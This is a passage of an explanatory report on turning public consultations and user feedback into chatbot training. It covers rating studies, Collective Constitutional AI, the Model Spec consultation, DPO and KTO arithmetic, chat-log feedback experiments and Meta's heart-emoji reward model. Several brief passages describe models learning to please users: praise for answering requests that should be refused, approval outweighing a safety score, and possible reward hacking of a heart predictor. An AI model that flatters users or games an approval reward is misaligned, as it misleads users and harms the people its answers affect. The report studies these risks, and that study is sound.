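These gaps are modest, and Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity ratings by politics, ethnicity, age or country. Members of the same group also often disagreed. Agreement within groups on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A developer who invites more women will shift the average a little but will not obtain a single view shared by women, because the women in this study disagreed with one another.

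### What models learned from each group

The researchers then fine-tuned seven fairly small open models that lacked the usual safety restrictions. They trained separate versions of the models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 1 and judged whether they showed emotional awareness.

Model versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between versions trained on White and Black participants' ratings was almost as large. Training on a group's ratings for one quality did not significantly change the score for the other.

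Conservative and Black participants rated emotional awareness more generously, yet the models trained on their ratings displayed less of it. Perhaps generous raters distinguish less sharply between good and bad replies, which leaves a model with less to learn. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and White participants. Ali and colleagues had two human experts check its scores on 50 replies and reported 85 per cent agreement. But the groups did not judge the models trained on their own ratings, so a lower score does not establish that a model served its group worse.

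### What the 53 and 22 per cent measure

The researchers built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings to test methods of handling disagreement. The table also shows the result of applying each method to the remark on which 60 raters disagreed with the other 40.

| Method | Target for the divided remark | Change in toxicity score in the study by Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 60 ones and 40 fives | −0.242 |
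| Average and round | 3 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 1 or 5, depending on the rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | None, as the remark drops out | −0.039 |

The 53 per cent in the abstract is how much larger the reduction of 0.242 is than the majority vote's 0.158. Ali and colleagues take it as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which also hides who disagreed with whom, did about as well as keeping every rating. In both methods, every rater's answer affects the target. The experiment therefore gives good reason to use all the answers, but less reason to think that the disagreement itself must stay visible.

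The study is also a weak test of majority rule. With about three raters and five possible answers, there must often have been no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This probably explains why majority voting did barely better than taking one person's answer. A vote among 100 raters would be much steadier. The methods also used different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many judgements as keeping one per reply. Requiring unanimity left only about 15 per cent of the replies, so that method may have failed mainly because it had too few examples.

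The 22 per cent figure comes from comparing a reduction of 0.242 with the five-point scale to 0.198 with a binary scale. A three-point scale gave 0.225. Participants used only the five-point scale. The researchers made the binary version afterwards by merging the degrees of agreement and discarding neutral answers, and they acknowledge that this may not fully preserve what people meant. The comparison therefore shows how much smaller the reduction is when a developer discards detail it already has. People who see only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down might use them differently, so the result is at best weak evidence that companies should offer finer scales.

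Neither percentage should be applied to a commercial chatbot. The models began without safety restrictions, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove, and all the replies that participants rated concerned gender. The sample came from two rich Western countries and had relatively few conservatives and older people. Adding emotional awareness as a second training goal also shrank the reduction in toxicity from 0.243 to 0.159.

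A more fundamental limitation is that the experiment measured toxicity, and a less toxic model may still ignore what a minority wants. The experiment also included no expert rules that the ratings could supplement or contradict. Ali and colleagues conclude that technical expertise should serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it. That is reasonable, but they tested how to process lay judgements, not how to balance them against expert rules.

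### Public votes that became principles

Experts have to guess the reason behind a rating, but in a consultation they can ask people for rules directly, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Working at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, they invited 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers also screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced junk answers.

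Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, insults, nonsense, and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

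They chose among the rest using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723.

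The measure scores a split between opinion groups differently from a split within them. Suppose 60 people support a statement that would allow the companion's remark, and 40 oppose it. If the supporters form one group and the opponents the other, the statement scores 1 × 0 = 0. If both groups divide 60 to 40, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It fails in both cases, though it would pass a simple majority vote.

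*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. A statement can pass only if at least 72.3 per cent of each opinion group would support it, which protects the smaller group from rules it dislikes. But the objection has force for anyone who wants a rule that most people don't care about, since no minority can pass one alone. A minority scattered across both groups can't block a rule either. The majority sometimes supports a minority's interests anyway, as when participants endorsed a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically address.

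The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public one put more weight on objectivity and more often described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid.

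Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes and did equally well in language and mathematics. People who compared the two found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public version was two to three percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions across the spectrum. The researchers thought this was because it declined more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so a chatbot that followed their rules would not necessarily express their views.

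How closely the model followed the rules is less certain, because the researchers had no direct measure of it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Participants also did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict, which the researchers left to the model. The researchers controlled the moderation, the cut-off and the final wording, although a published formula made it harder to drop a popular statement merely because they disliked it.

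### From rankings to OpenAI's Model Spec

Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives. For a further consultation, published in August 2025, the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the Model Spec itself.

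A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. It agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI says that the model's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec.

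The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher studied the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that indirect signs of suicidal intent mattered in one conversation, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can read only so many responses, so the better method will be hard to use with a larger public.

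OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision, weighing the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Spec. They adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the project, lists tailored content and erotica among the deferred areas. The company did not take its final proposals back to participants, so they never confirmed that the new wording matched what they had meant.

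OpenAI had a case for holding back. Participants judged each reply in isolation, and OpenAI points out that someone might approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance. An answer that seems fine in one conversation could also help somebody run a campaign of targeted political persuasion. Experts are supposed to notice such risks. But OpenAI itself identified the risks, judged how serious they were and decided whether they outweighed what the public wanted, so the exercise was advisory.

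OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. When participants split 60 to 40 on a question, experts learn little from this method beyond the fact that participants disagree.

Smaller tools aim to help individuals write rules. *C3AI* describes an interactive tool by Petridis and colleagues for writing the principles in a chatbot's prompt, but they did not fine-tune a model on the results or test how well the principles steered one. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) cites work on "inverse constitutional AI", which compresses preferences into principles. Different principles can lead to the same preference, so it helps to ask people for their reasons, as OpenAI did. It would help further to ask them afterwards whether the resulting principle is right.

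### Invited raters and volunteers

Everyone in these consultations had accepted an invitation. Users who flag a reply do so without being asked, and very few of them do it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, through about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of those turns, or 0.6 per cent.

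Such a small response would matter less if the people who clicked were typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that the raters are self-selected and may be more likely to rate exchanges that went notably well or badly. The study therefore uses the ratings to follow trends over time and cautions against comparing their absolute rates with those in general traffic. This approach also suits developers, because a sudden rise in complaints after an update is informative even if the complainers are unusual, provided that the same sorts of people complain before and after.

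Differences in willingness to complain can badly distort feedback totals. Suppose two equally large groups find a remark equally offensive, but four in every 100 members of one group flag it and only one in 100 of the other. The first group then supplies 80 per cent of the flags. The developer can't tell from a thumbs-down alone which group a user belongs to, and so can't correct the imbalance by giving the quieter group more weight. Collecting personal details would allow this correction, but with some loss of privacy. When and where users react also biases the feedback.

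Some users stay silent because of how feedback systems are designed. In interviews with 16 people, *Feedback by Design* (2026) identified barriers that deter users from giving chatbots good feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which tested feedback features with eBay users and staff, found that the requests often offered users no clear benefit. Saying that feedback will improve the model mainly describes a benefit to the company. A request for "helpful feedback" can imply that other kinds are unwelcome, which may well discourage someone with a complaint. Participants liked a brief thank-you message, and several took it as a sign that the company would take their comments seriously. Better wording might bring in more people, but they may not resemble those who still give no feedback.

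Invited panels also have gaps. Of the people Ali and colleagues recruited, 44 per cent were 30 or younger and only 4 per cent were over 60. But researchers can see such gaps in a panel and weight the answers or recruit again. They also know how many people saw a reply and found nothing wrong with it, whereas a user who doesn't flag a reply may have approved of it, ignored it or given up on the app.

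Volunteers who flag a response have seen the conversation it came from. A stranger who reads one line from a companion can say whether it sounds sexist, but can't easily tell whether the user had asked for a chauvinist or had spent an hour begging the character to stop. It would probably be sensible to use flags to identify problems, then ask an invited panel how widely people share the objection, and have experts explain publicly why they accept or reject the result. None of the three consultations worked this way, because none started from complaints about ordinary use. Ali and colleagues drew their prompts from existing tests, Huang and colleagues began with statements they had chosen themselves, and OpenAI's staff selected the prompts.

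## Training experiments: turning corrections and ratings into model updates

Someone has to turn user feedback into training data before it can change a chatbot's weights, and the form of that data depends on the kind of feedback. An edited reply contains a better answer, a written complaint gives a reason, and a thumbs-down shows only that the user disliked the reply. A follow-up message such as "no, I meant the other one" may hint at all three. Researchers have tried to train models on most of these kinds of feedback, using logs of real conversations. They usually report improvements, but finding out how much of the improvement came from the users takes some work.

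### An edit becomes a preference pair

Suppose the woman whose companion told her "You're just a woman" rewrites the line as an apology. The developer stores her version and the insult as a preference pair, along with the conversation up to that point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, the method in the example of the 100 raters, as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the chatbot for reference. Let *x* be the conversation so far and *y* a reply. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the chatbot in training gives that reply, and π₀(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Their log-probability ratio is

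*r* = log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ).

It is zero when training starts, positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. With *r*⁺ for the corrected reply and *r*⁻ for the flagged one, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻) ).

As before, σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

The formula comes from RLHF, which trains a chatbot to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that if a chatbot achieves this maximum, the reward can be calculated from its probabilities. The reward equals β*r* plus a term that depends only on the conversation. That term is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which is why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

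Suppose β = 0.1 and training has already brought the log ratios to +2 for the corrected reply and −1 for the flagged one. The apology is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the frozen copy, and the insult about 37 per cent as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554, down from about 0.693 at the start, when the margin was zero. The next update raises the probability of the apology and lowers that of the insult, but its effect is slightly weaker than the first update's because a pair contributes less as its margin grows.

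The loss depends only on the gap between the ratios, so DPO can widen that gap while making the chatbot less likely to write either the apology or the insult. If the ratios were −1 and −4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.554, though both replies would have become less likely. This can happen because the same weights produce both replies, and an edited reply often shares most of its words with the original.

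### A thumbs-down becomes a single label

If the woman only presses thumbs-down, the developer has a bad reply and nothing to set against it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use such a label on its own. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. The loss, as *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, has one form for replies that users liked and another for replies that they disliked:

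- for a desirable reply, λ_D (1 − σ( β(*r* − *z*) ))
- for an undesirable reply, λ_U σ( β(*r* − *z*) )

The ratio *r* and the functions are as before. The reference point *z* measures how far the chatbot has drifted overall from the frozen copy. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, averages this drift over all the prompts in the data. A liked reply therefore gets credit only if its likelihood has risen more than that of the chatbot's replies in general. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. A company that receives 15 complaints for every compliment can give each compliment 15 times the weight of a complaint.

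For the flagged insult, with *r* at −1, β at 0.1, λ_U at 1 and *z* at 0 for simplicity, the loss is σ(−0.1), or about 0.475. It was 0.5 before training and keeps falling as the insult becomes less likely. Since the probabilities of all replies add up to one, some other replies must become more likely, but the label doesn't specify which. The chatbot might apologise, refuse to go on or produce a different insult.

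*KTO* (2024) reports experiments in which its method matched or outperformed methods based on preference pairs. This is encouraging for developers, who have far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than edits, but they still need to interpret those ratings correctly.

### A complaint guides a new answer

A model can try to correct a faulty reply itself if it has a written complaint to work from. The developer shows a language model the conversation, the faulty reply and the complaint, and asks for a better reply. The complaint replaces the criticism that the assistant in Bai and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* wrote of its own answers.

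The developer then removes the complaint and trains the chatbot to give the new reply *y* to the original message *x*, so that the next user gets the better answer without having to object. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the chatbot to imitate the new reply word by word. Its loss is −log π(*y* | *x*), which falls as the new reply becomes more likely. This loss doesn't use the old reply. A developer who also wants to make the old reply less likely can pair it with the new one and use DPO.

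If the model that writes the new answer is stronger than the chatbot in training, the chatbot may improve by copying it, even if the complaint was useless. Researchers call this distillation, and it complicates several of the experiments below.

### A follow-up message shows what the reply should have been

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a method that doesn't need a rewritten answer. They show the chatbot the user's next message and measure how likely it would have been to write its earlier reply with that message in view. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that they wanted only YES or NO.

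For each token (a word or part of a word) in the original reply, the method compares two probabilities from the same model:

*A* = log π(token | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) − log π(token | *x*, earlier tokens)

The symbol *o* stands for the user's follow-up. Suppose the chatbot first gave the comma after YES a probability of 0.5, but gives it 0.05 after seeing the complaint. Then *A* is about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely there. If the probability of YES itself rises from 0.8 to 0.9, *A* is about +0.12, and training makes YES slightly more likely. The complaint therefore makes it possible to discourage the superfluous words without discouraging the right answer, which a thumbs-down on the whole reply could not do. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities with and without the follow-up are nearly equal, and training changes hardly anything.

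This is self-distillation, since the chatbot learns from a better-informed version of itself. It works only to the extent that the chatbot already understands complaints. There is separate evidence that detailed feedback helps. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on criticism of each step of its reasoning, and it did 16 percentage points better than one trained on a binary reward. However, another model wrote the criticism, and few users would criticize a reply in such detail.

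### Finding feedback in chat logs

None of these methods needs a feedback button if users already say in conversation what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 223 conversations and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times (supplying the correction in 18 of those), asked for clarification 24 times, and praised a reply only nine times.

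In a Meta study, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 26.5 per cent of user messages as new attempts that contained feedback. Developers using Cider Chat clicked a thumb on only 0.6 per cent of turns. Even allowing for different users and classifier errors, people give much more feedback by typing than by clicking.

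Finding feedback automatically is harder. The 2024 study used Mixtral, an open language model, to mark passages that fit its five categories of feedback. Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the manual annotations and 76 did not, though the researchers considered many of these mismatches debatable. It also missed 43 of the 101 manually annotated cases. The researchers still ran it on the whole collection and obtained about 174,000 examples, with about 15 complaints for each compliment.

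Users rarely praise a chatbot, and some of their praise is misplaced. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In some of the exchanges they read, users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who rewards a chatbot for every compliment will teach it to answer such requests.

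People's own edits are largely missing from this research. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues that infers preferences from edits, but public chat logs record messages, not edits. In the experiments on preference pairs, a model therefore writes the better reply, so the pairs reflect users' corrections less directly than their name suggests.

### How much of the improvement came from users

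Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned three open models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human annotator, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the originals' in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4 gave similar results when it judged the answers. But the original models had only been pretrained on text, not trained to act as chatbots, so fine-tuning on almost any conversations might have helped.

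The researchers tested for this by training the largest model, Mistral-7B, on randomly chosen conversations instead. GPT-4 preferred that version to the original 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the version trained on praised replies. Most of the gain therefore came from training on conversations, whether or not users had praised the replies. Adding complaints through KTO raised the figure from 78 to 79 per cent. Both differences favour user feedback, but they are small, and the human annotator did not judge the random-conversation version.

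*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a different comparison. The team, mostly at Microsoft, had GPT-4 search WildChat for signs of user satisfaction and dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want, such as short, direct answers, and wrote a new reply with that summary as an instruction. The researchers paired this reply, as the better one, with the reply that had annoyed the user. They fine-tuned three open models on the better replies and then applied DPO to the pairs. In a second version, each model wrote both replies itself.

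After training on user feedback, the win rate of Phi 3, one of the three, rose from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares answers and allows for their length. But Phi 3 also reached 32.5 per cent after training on pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 wrote and chose the answers without users. Qwen 2 did slightly better with the UltraFeedback pairs, at 40.6 per cent against 39.4. User feedback made a clearer difference when Qwen 2 had written its own training answers, at 42.6 per cent against 38.3. The benefit of user feedback therefore seems real, but much smaller than the total gain over the untrained model.

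Shi and colleagues also tested the models on conversations from users outside the training set. They grouped these conversations by topic and preference, then took the ten examples closest to the rest of the group from each of 70 groups, to learn what most people prefer. A complaint that only a few users would make therefore had little chance of affecting the result, so the 40 objectors among the 100 raters might do no better here than under a majority vote.

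Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to separate what a complaint contributes from what a stronger model contributes. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each message that had drawn a complaint. For one, it saw the original reply and the complaint. For the other, it saw only the message. The researchers also collected new answers to random messages. They trained two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 answers of one kind at a time, and compared them with models trained by KTO on the bare praise and complaints. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

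| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to messages that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

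Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but markedly worse ones on the hard requests, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Training on LMSYS conversations gave similar results, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on the short questions either. The bare labels look weak in every column. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. This is plausible, though they didn't test it.

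Jin and colleagues at Meta had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its own answers instead of using the stronger model. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write the assistant's replies. The users were therefore complaining about ChatGPT's replies rather than the ones in the training pairs, although Llama wrote its replies to fit the surrounding messages. The researchers paired each answer with its rewrite and applied DPO. They also supplied a short summary of each user's preferences, which they call a persona.

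OpenAI's o3 model then compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations held back from training. Llama won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent afterwards. When the researchers repeated the procedure without giving Llama the complaints, it won 46.3 per cent, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. In another version, a reward model used the user's persona to pick the best and worst of 64 candidate answers. This version won 51.3 per cent, against 47.9 per cent without the persona.

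Ten people also compared answers, 50 each, and preferred the complaint-trained model to the original Llama 72.6 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the o3 result doesn't depend only on using o3 as the judge. But the study doesn't report a human comparison with the version trained without complaints, so the human ratings show that the whole procedure works, but not whether the users' words made the difference.

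Kleine Buening and colleagues ran the cleanest test, because no other model wrote answers for the chatbot to copy. They trained four open models on 14,000 of the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge also rose a little. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard technical prompts.

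Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the old replies in the data, some of them from GPT-3.5, halved its AlpacaEval score. So what it learned from the same conversations under the new method must have come mainly from the users' reactions and its own ability to interpret them. When the researchers used randomly chosen conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval shrank to 1.4 points and its score on technical prompts fell slightly. Gains of one to three points are modest, but easier to attribute to users than the larger gains in the other studies.

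The method can also adapt a chatbot to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise and casual answers, Qwen3-4B's replies beat those of the untrained version over 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model adapted quickly. Further feedback therefore seems to undo changes to the weights more easily than deleting a pair from a training set would. However, another language model played the user and judged the answers, and its complaints were presumably more consistent than people's are.

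### What model judges miss

Nearly all these results depend on a model judging the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges overlook the improvements that feedback produces. Their paper is partly a reply to Liu and colleagues.

One experiment used 500 hard prompts with good answers. Gemini 3 Flash inserted small errors into the answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or removing a condition from a line of code, and wrote feedback on each error. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers with and without that feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without it, while Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it.

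Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each pair of revisions without being told about the error. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the mistake, the judge should always have preferred it, but it did so in 54.6 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 80.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B's. The difference is probably because a strong judge can more easily spot the errors that a small model misses. A judge tends to miss the same mistakes as a model of similar ability, and developers most need user feedback in those cases.

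A third part of the experiment varied how detailed the feedback was. Feedback explaining how to fix the error raised the small model's success rate by about 32 percentage points. Feedback that only identified the problem raised it by 17, and feedback that only indicated there was a problem raised it by 10. A thumbs-down is closest to the last of these, so a company that collects only thumbs ratings gives up roughly two thirds of the gain that full corrections could bring.

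The researchers repeated the main comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations and again found that feedback led to more issues being fixed. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89 per cent with feedback and 70 per cent without it. This result is much less reliable because a model decided whether each issue was fixed, and its decisions agreed with a human's only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 for the planted errors. The researchers also revised single answers and did not train any models. The study gives good reason to distrust the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but it does not show that the models in that experiment had improved.

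### Where the experts' rules can enter

Experts can intervene at four points between a user's complaint and a new release. The first is choosing the data. Someone has to discard praise for harmful answers, deliberately bad feedback and quarrels that people enjoyed as role-play, and decide which complaints should apply to everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their filter classified 47.9 per cent of real feedback as relevant to all users who asked the same thing. The rest might still be worth storing for the individual, so this filter could send each flag to either the training set or a personalised knowledge base.

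Filtering can have a very large effect. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, training on unfiltered rewrites improved the user-based score by only 2.5 points, while filtering with reward models raised the improvement to 23.4. The filter removed any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. In a sense, the experiment already combined central standards with user feedback, because the reward model's standard for a good answer could override the feedback. However, the filter selected for quality, so a pleasant answer to a dangerous request might pass it.

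Developers have a second opportunity to apply expert rules after a model has rewritten an answer. Another model can compare the new answer with the written specification and reject or revise it if it breaks a rule. If a user complains that a companion isn't contemptuous enough of women, his complaint would then produce no training pair, however clearly he explains it. Shi and colleagues came closest to this. They told the model that wrote the preferred replies, "The response should be safe," and used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. Such a short instruction leaves a lot to the model's judgement, and they admit that their precautions are not foolproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's follow-up, so that the chatbot uses them to interpret the complaint, but they did not try it.

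The third possibility is a separate safety reward, which applies when a developer trains with reinforcement learning on user ratings or on emoji reactions, as Meta did in live trials. Suppose a user wants agreement that his wife deserves contempt. A reply that agrees scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.2 for safety, while one that disagrees scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer adds half the safety score to the approval score, the reply that agrees scores higher, 1.0 to 0.85. If the safety score counts in full, the reply that disagrees scores higher, 1.3 to 1.1. The experts' rule therefore changes the result only if it has enough weight. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which thumbs data helped to weaken the main reward signal, suggests that companies can get this weighting wrong. A minimum safety score that no amount of approval can offset would be more dependable, though it would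 need a safety model good enough to justify overriding user approval.

Finally, experts can test the finished model and refuse to release it. This protects users from faults that earlier checks missed, as long as the tests cover them, but the developer can't learn from these tests which of 50,000 pieces of feedback caused a fault.

| Experiment | Experts' rules used in training | Who judged the result |
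|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | None beyond the choice of feedback categories | One human annotator, GPT-4 and two reward models |
| Shi and colleagues | Moderation filter and a one-line safety instruction | GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | None | GPT-4 |
| Jin and colleagues | Quality filter based on reward models | o3, GPT-4 Turbo and ten recruited people |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None, apart from Shi and colleagues' selection of conversations | Standard benchmarks, some with model judges, and simulated users |

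None of the five experiments used a separate safety reward in training or checked rewritten answers against a full specification. Their main tests measured helpfulness, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, so a model could have become more willing to help with a crime and still scored well. The users who had complained were also never asked whether the new answers were what they had wanted. Asking them is impossible with anonymous logs, but a company that runs its own chatbot could add the question to its interface.

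## Live trials: user reactions as a training reward at Meta

Meta's researchers can give a retrained model to some of the company's millions of chatbot users and count their reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn more heart emojis. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tried to get people to chat more with the AI characters that users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both teams built user-signal models. Han and colleagues used theirs directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, while Nie and colleagues decided that such models were unsuitable for that and gave users' reactions a much smaller role.

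### Why Meta chose the heart

A Meta AI user can press and hold a reply and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and connected with long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they also checked whether hearts and thumbs were related to new users still being active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down.

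The calculation adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on their first day, but it can't show that training for hearts would make anyone stay, because people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction that only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive.

The hearts came mostly from a few kinds of conversation: emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often sent one to end a chat on a warm note, which caused trouble later.

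### Training a model to predict a rare emoji

A million ordinary messages contain about 1,000 hearts, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time without learning anything. The researchers therefore put together a million examples, 10 per cent of which had a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

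A small version of Meta's Llama 3 learned to estimate *p*, the probability that a user will react to a reply with a heart. The loss is −log *p* if the reply got a heart and −log(1 − *p*) if it didn't. If the model estimates *p* at 0.2, the loss is about 1.61 with a heart and 0.22 without one. Training therefore raises the estimate sharply after a heart and lowers it slightly otherwise.

The zeros are much harder to interpret than the ones because users can have many reasons for not reacting, just as they can for not flagging a reply. The insult "You're just a woman" would get a zero, as would a correct answer about train times.

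Users also give hearts to single replies instead of choosing between pairs. To test whether this mattered, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgements from Anthropic, dropped one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining single labels. It was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on the pairs. This is encouraging, although every label in that dataset came from a deliberate comparison, whereas most of the zeros in the heart data mean only that the user did not react.

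The finished model, which the team calls P[Love], scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The team suggests using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. But nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking.

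### Three rewards and three weights

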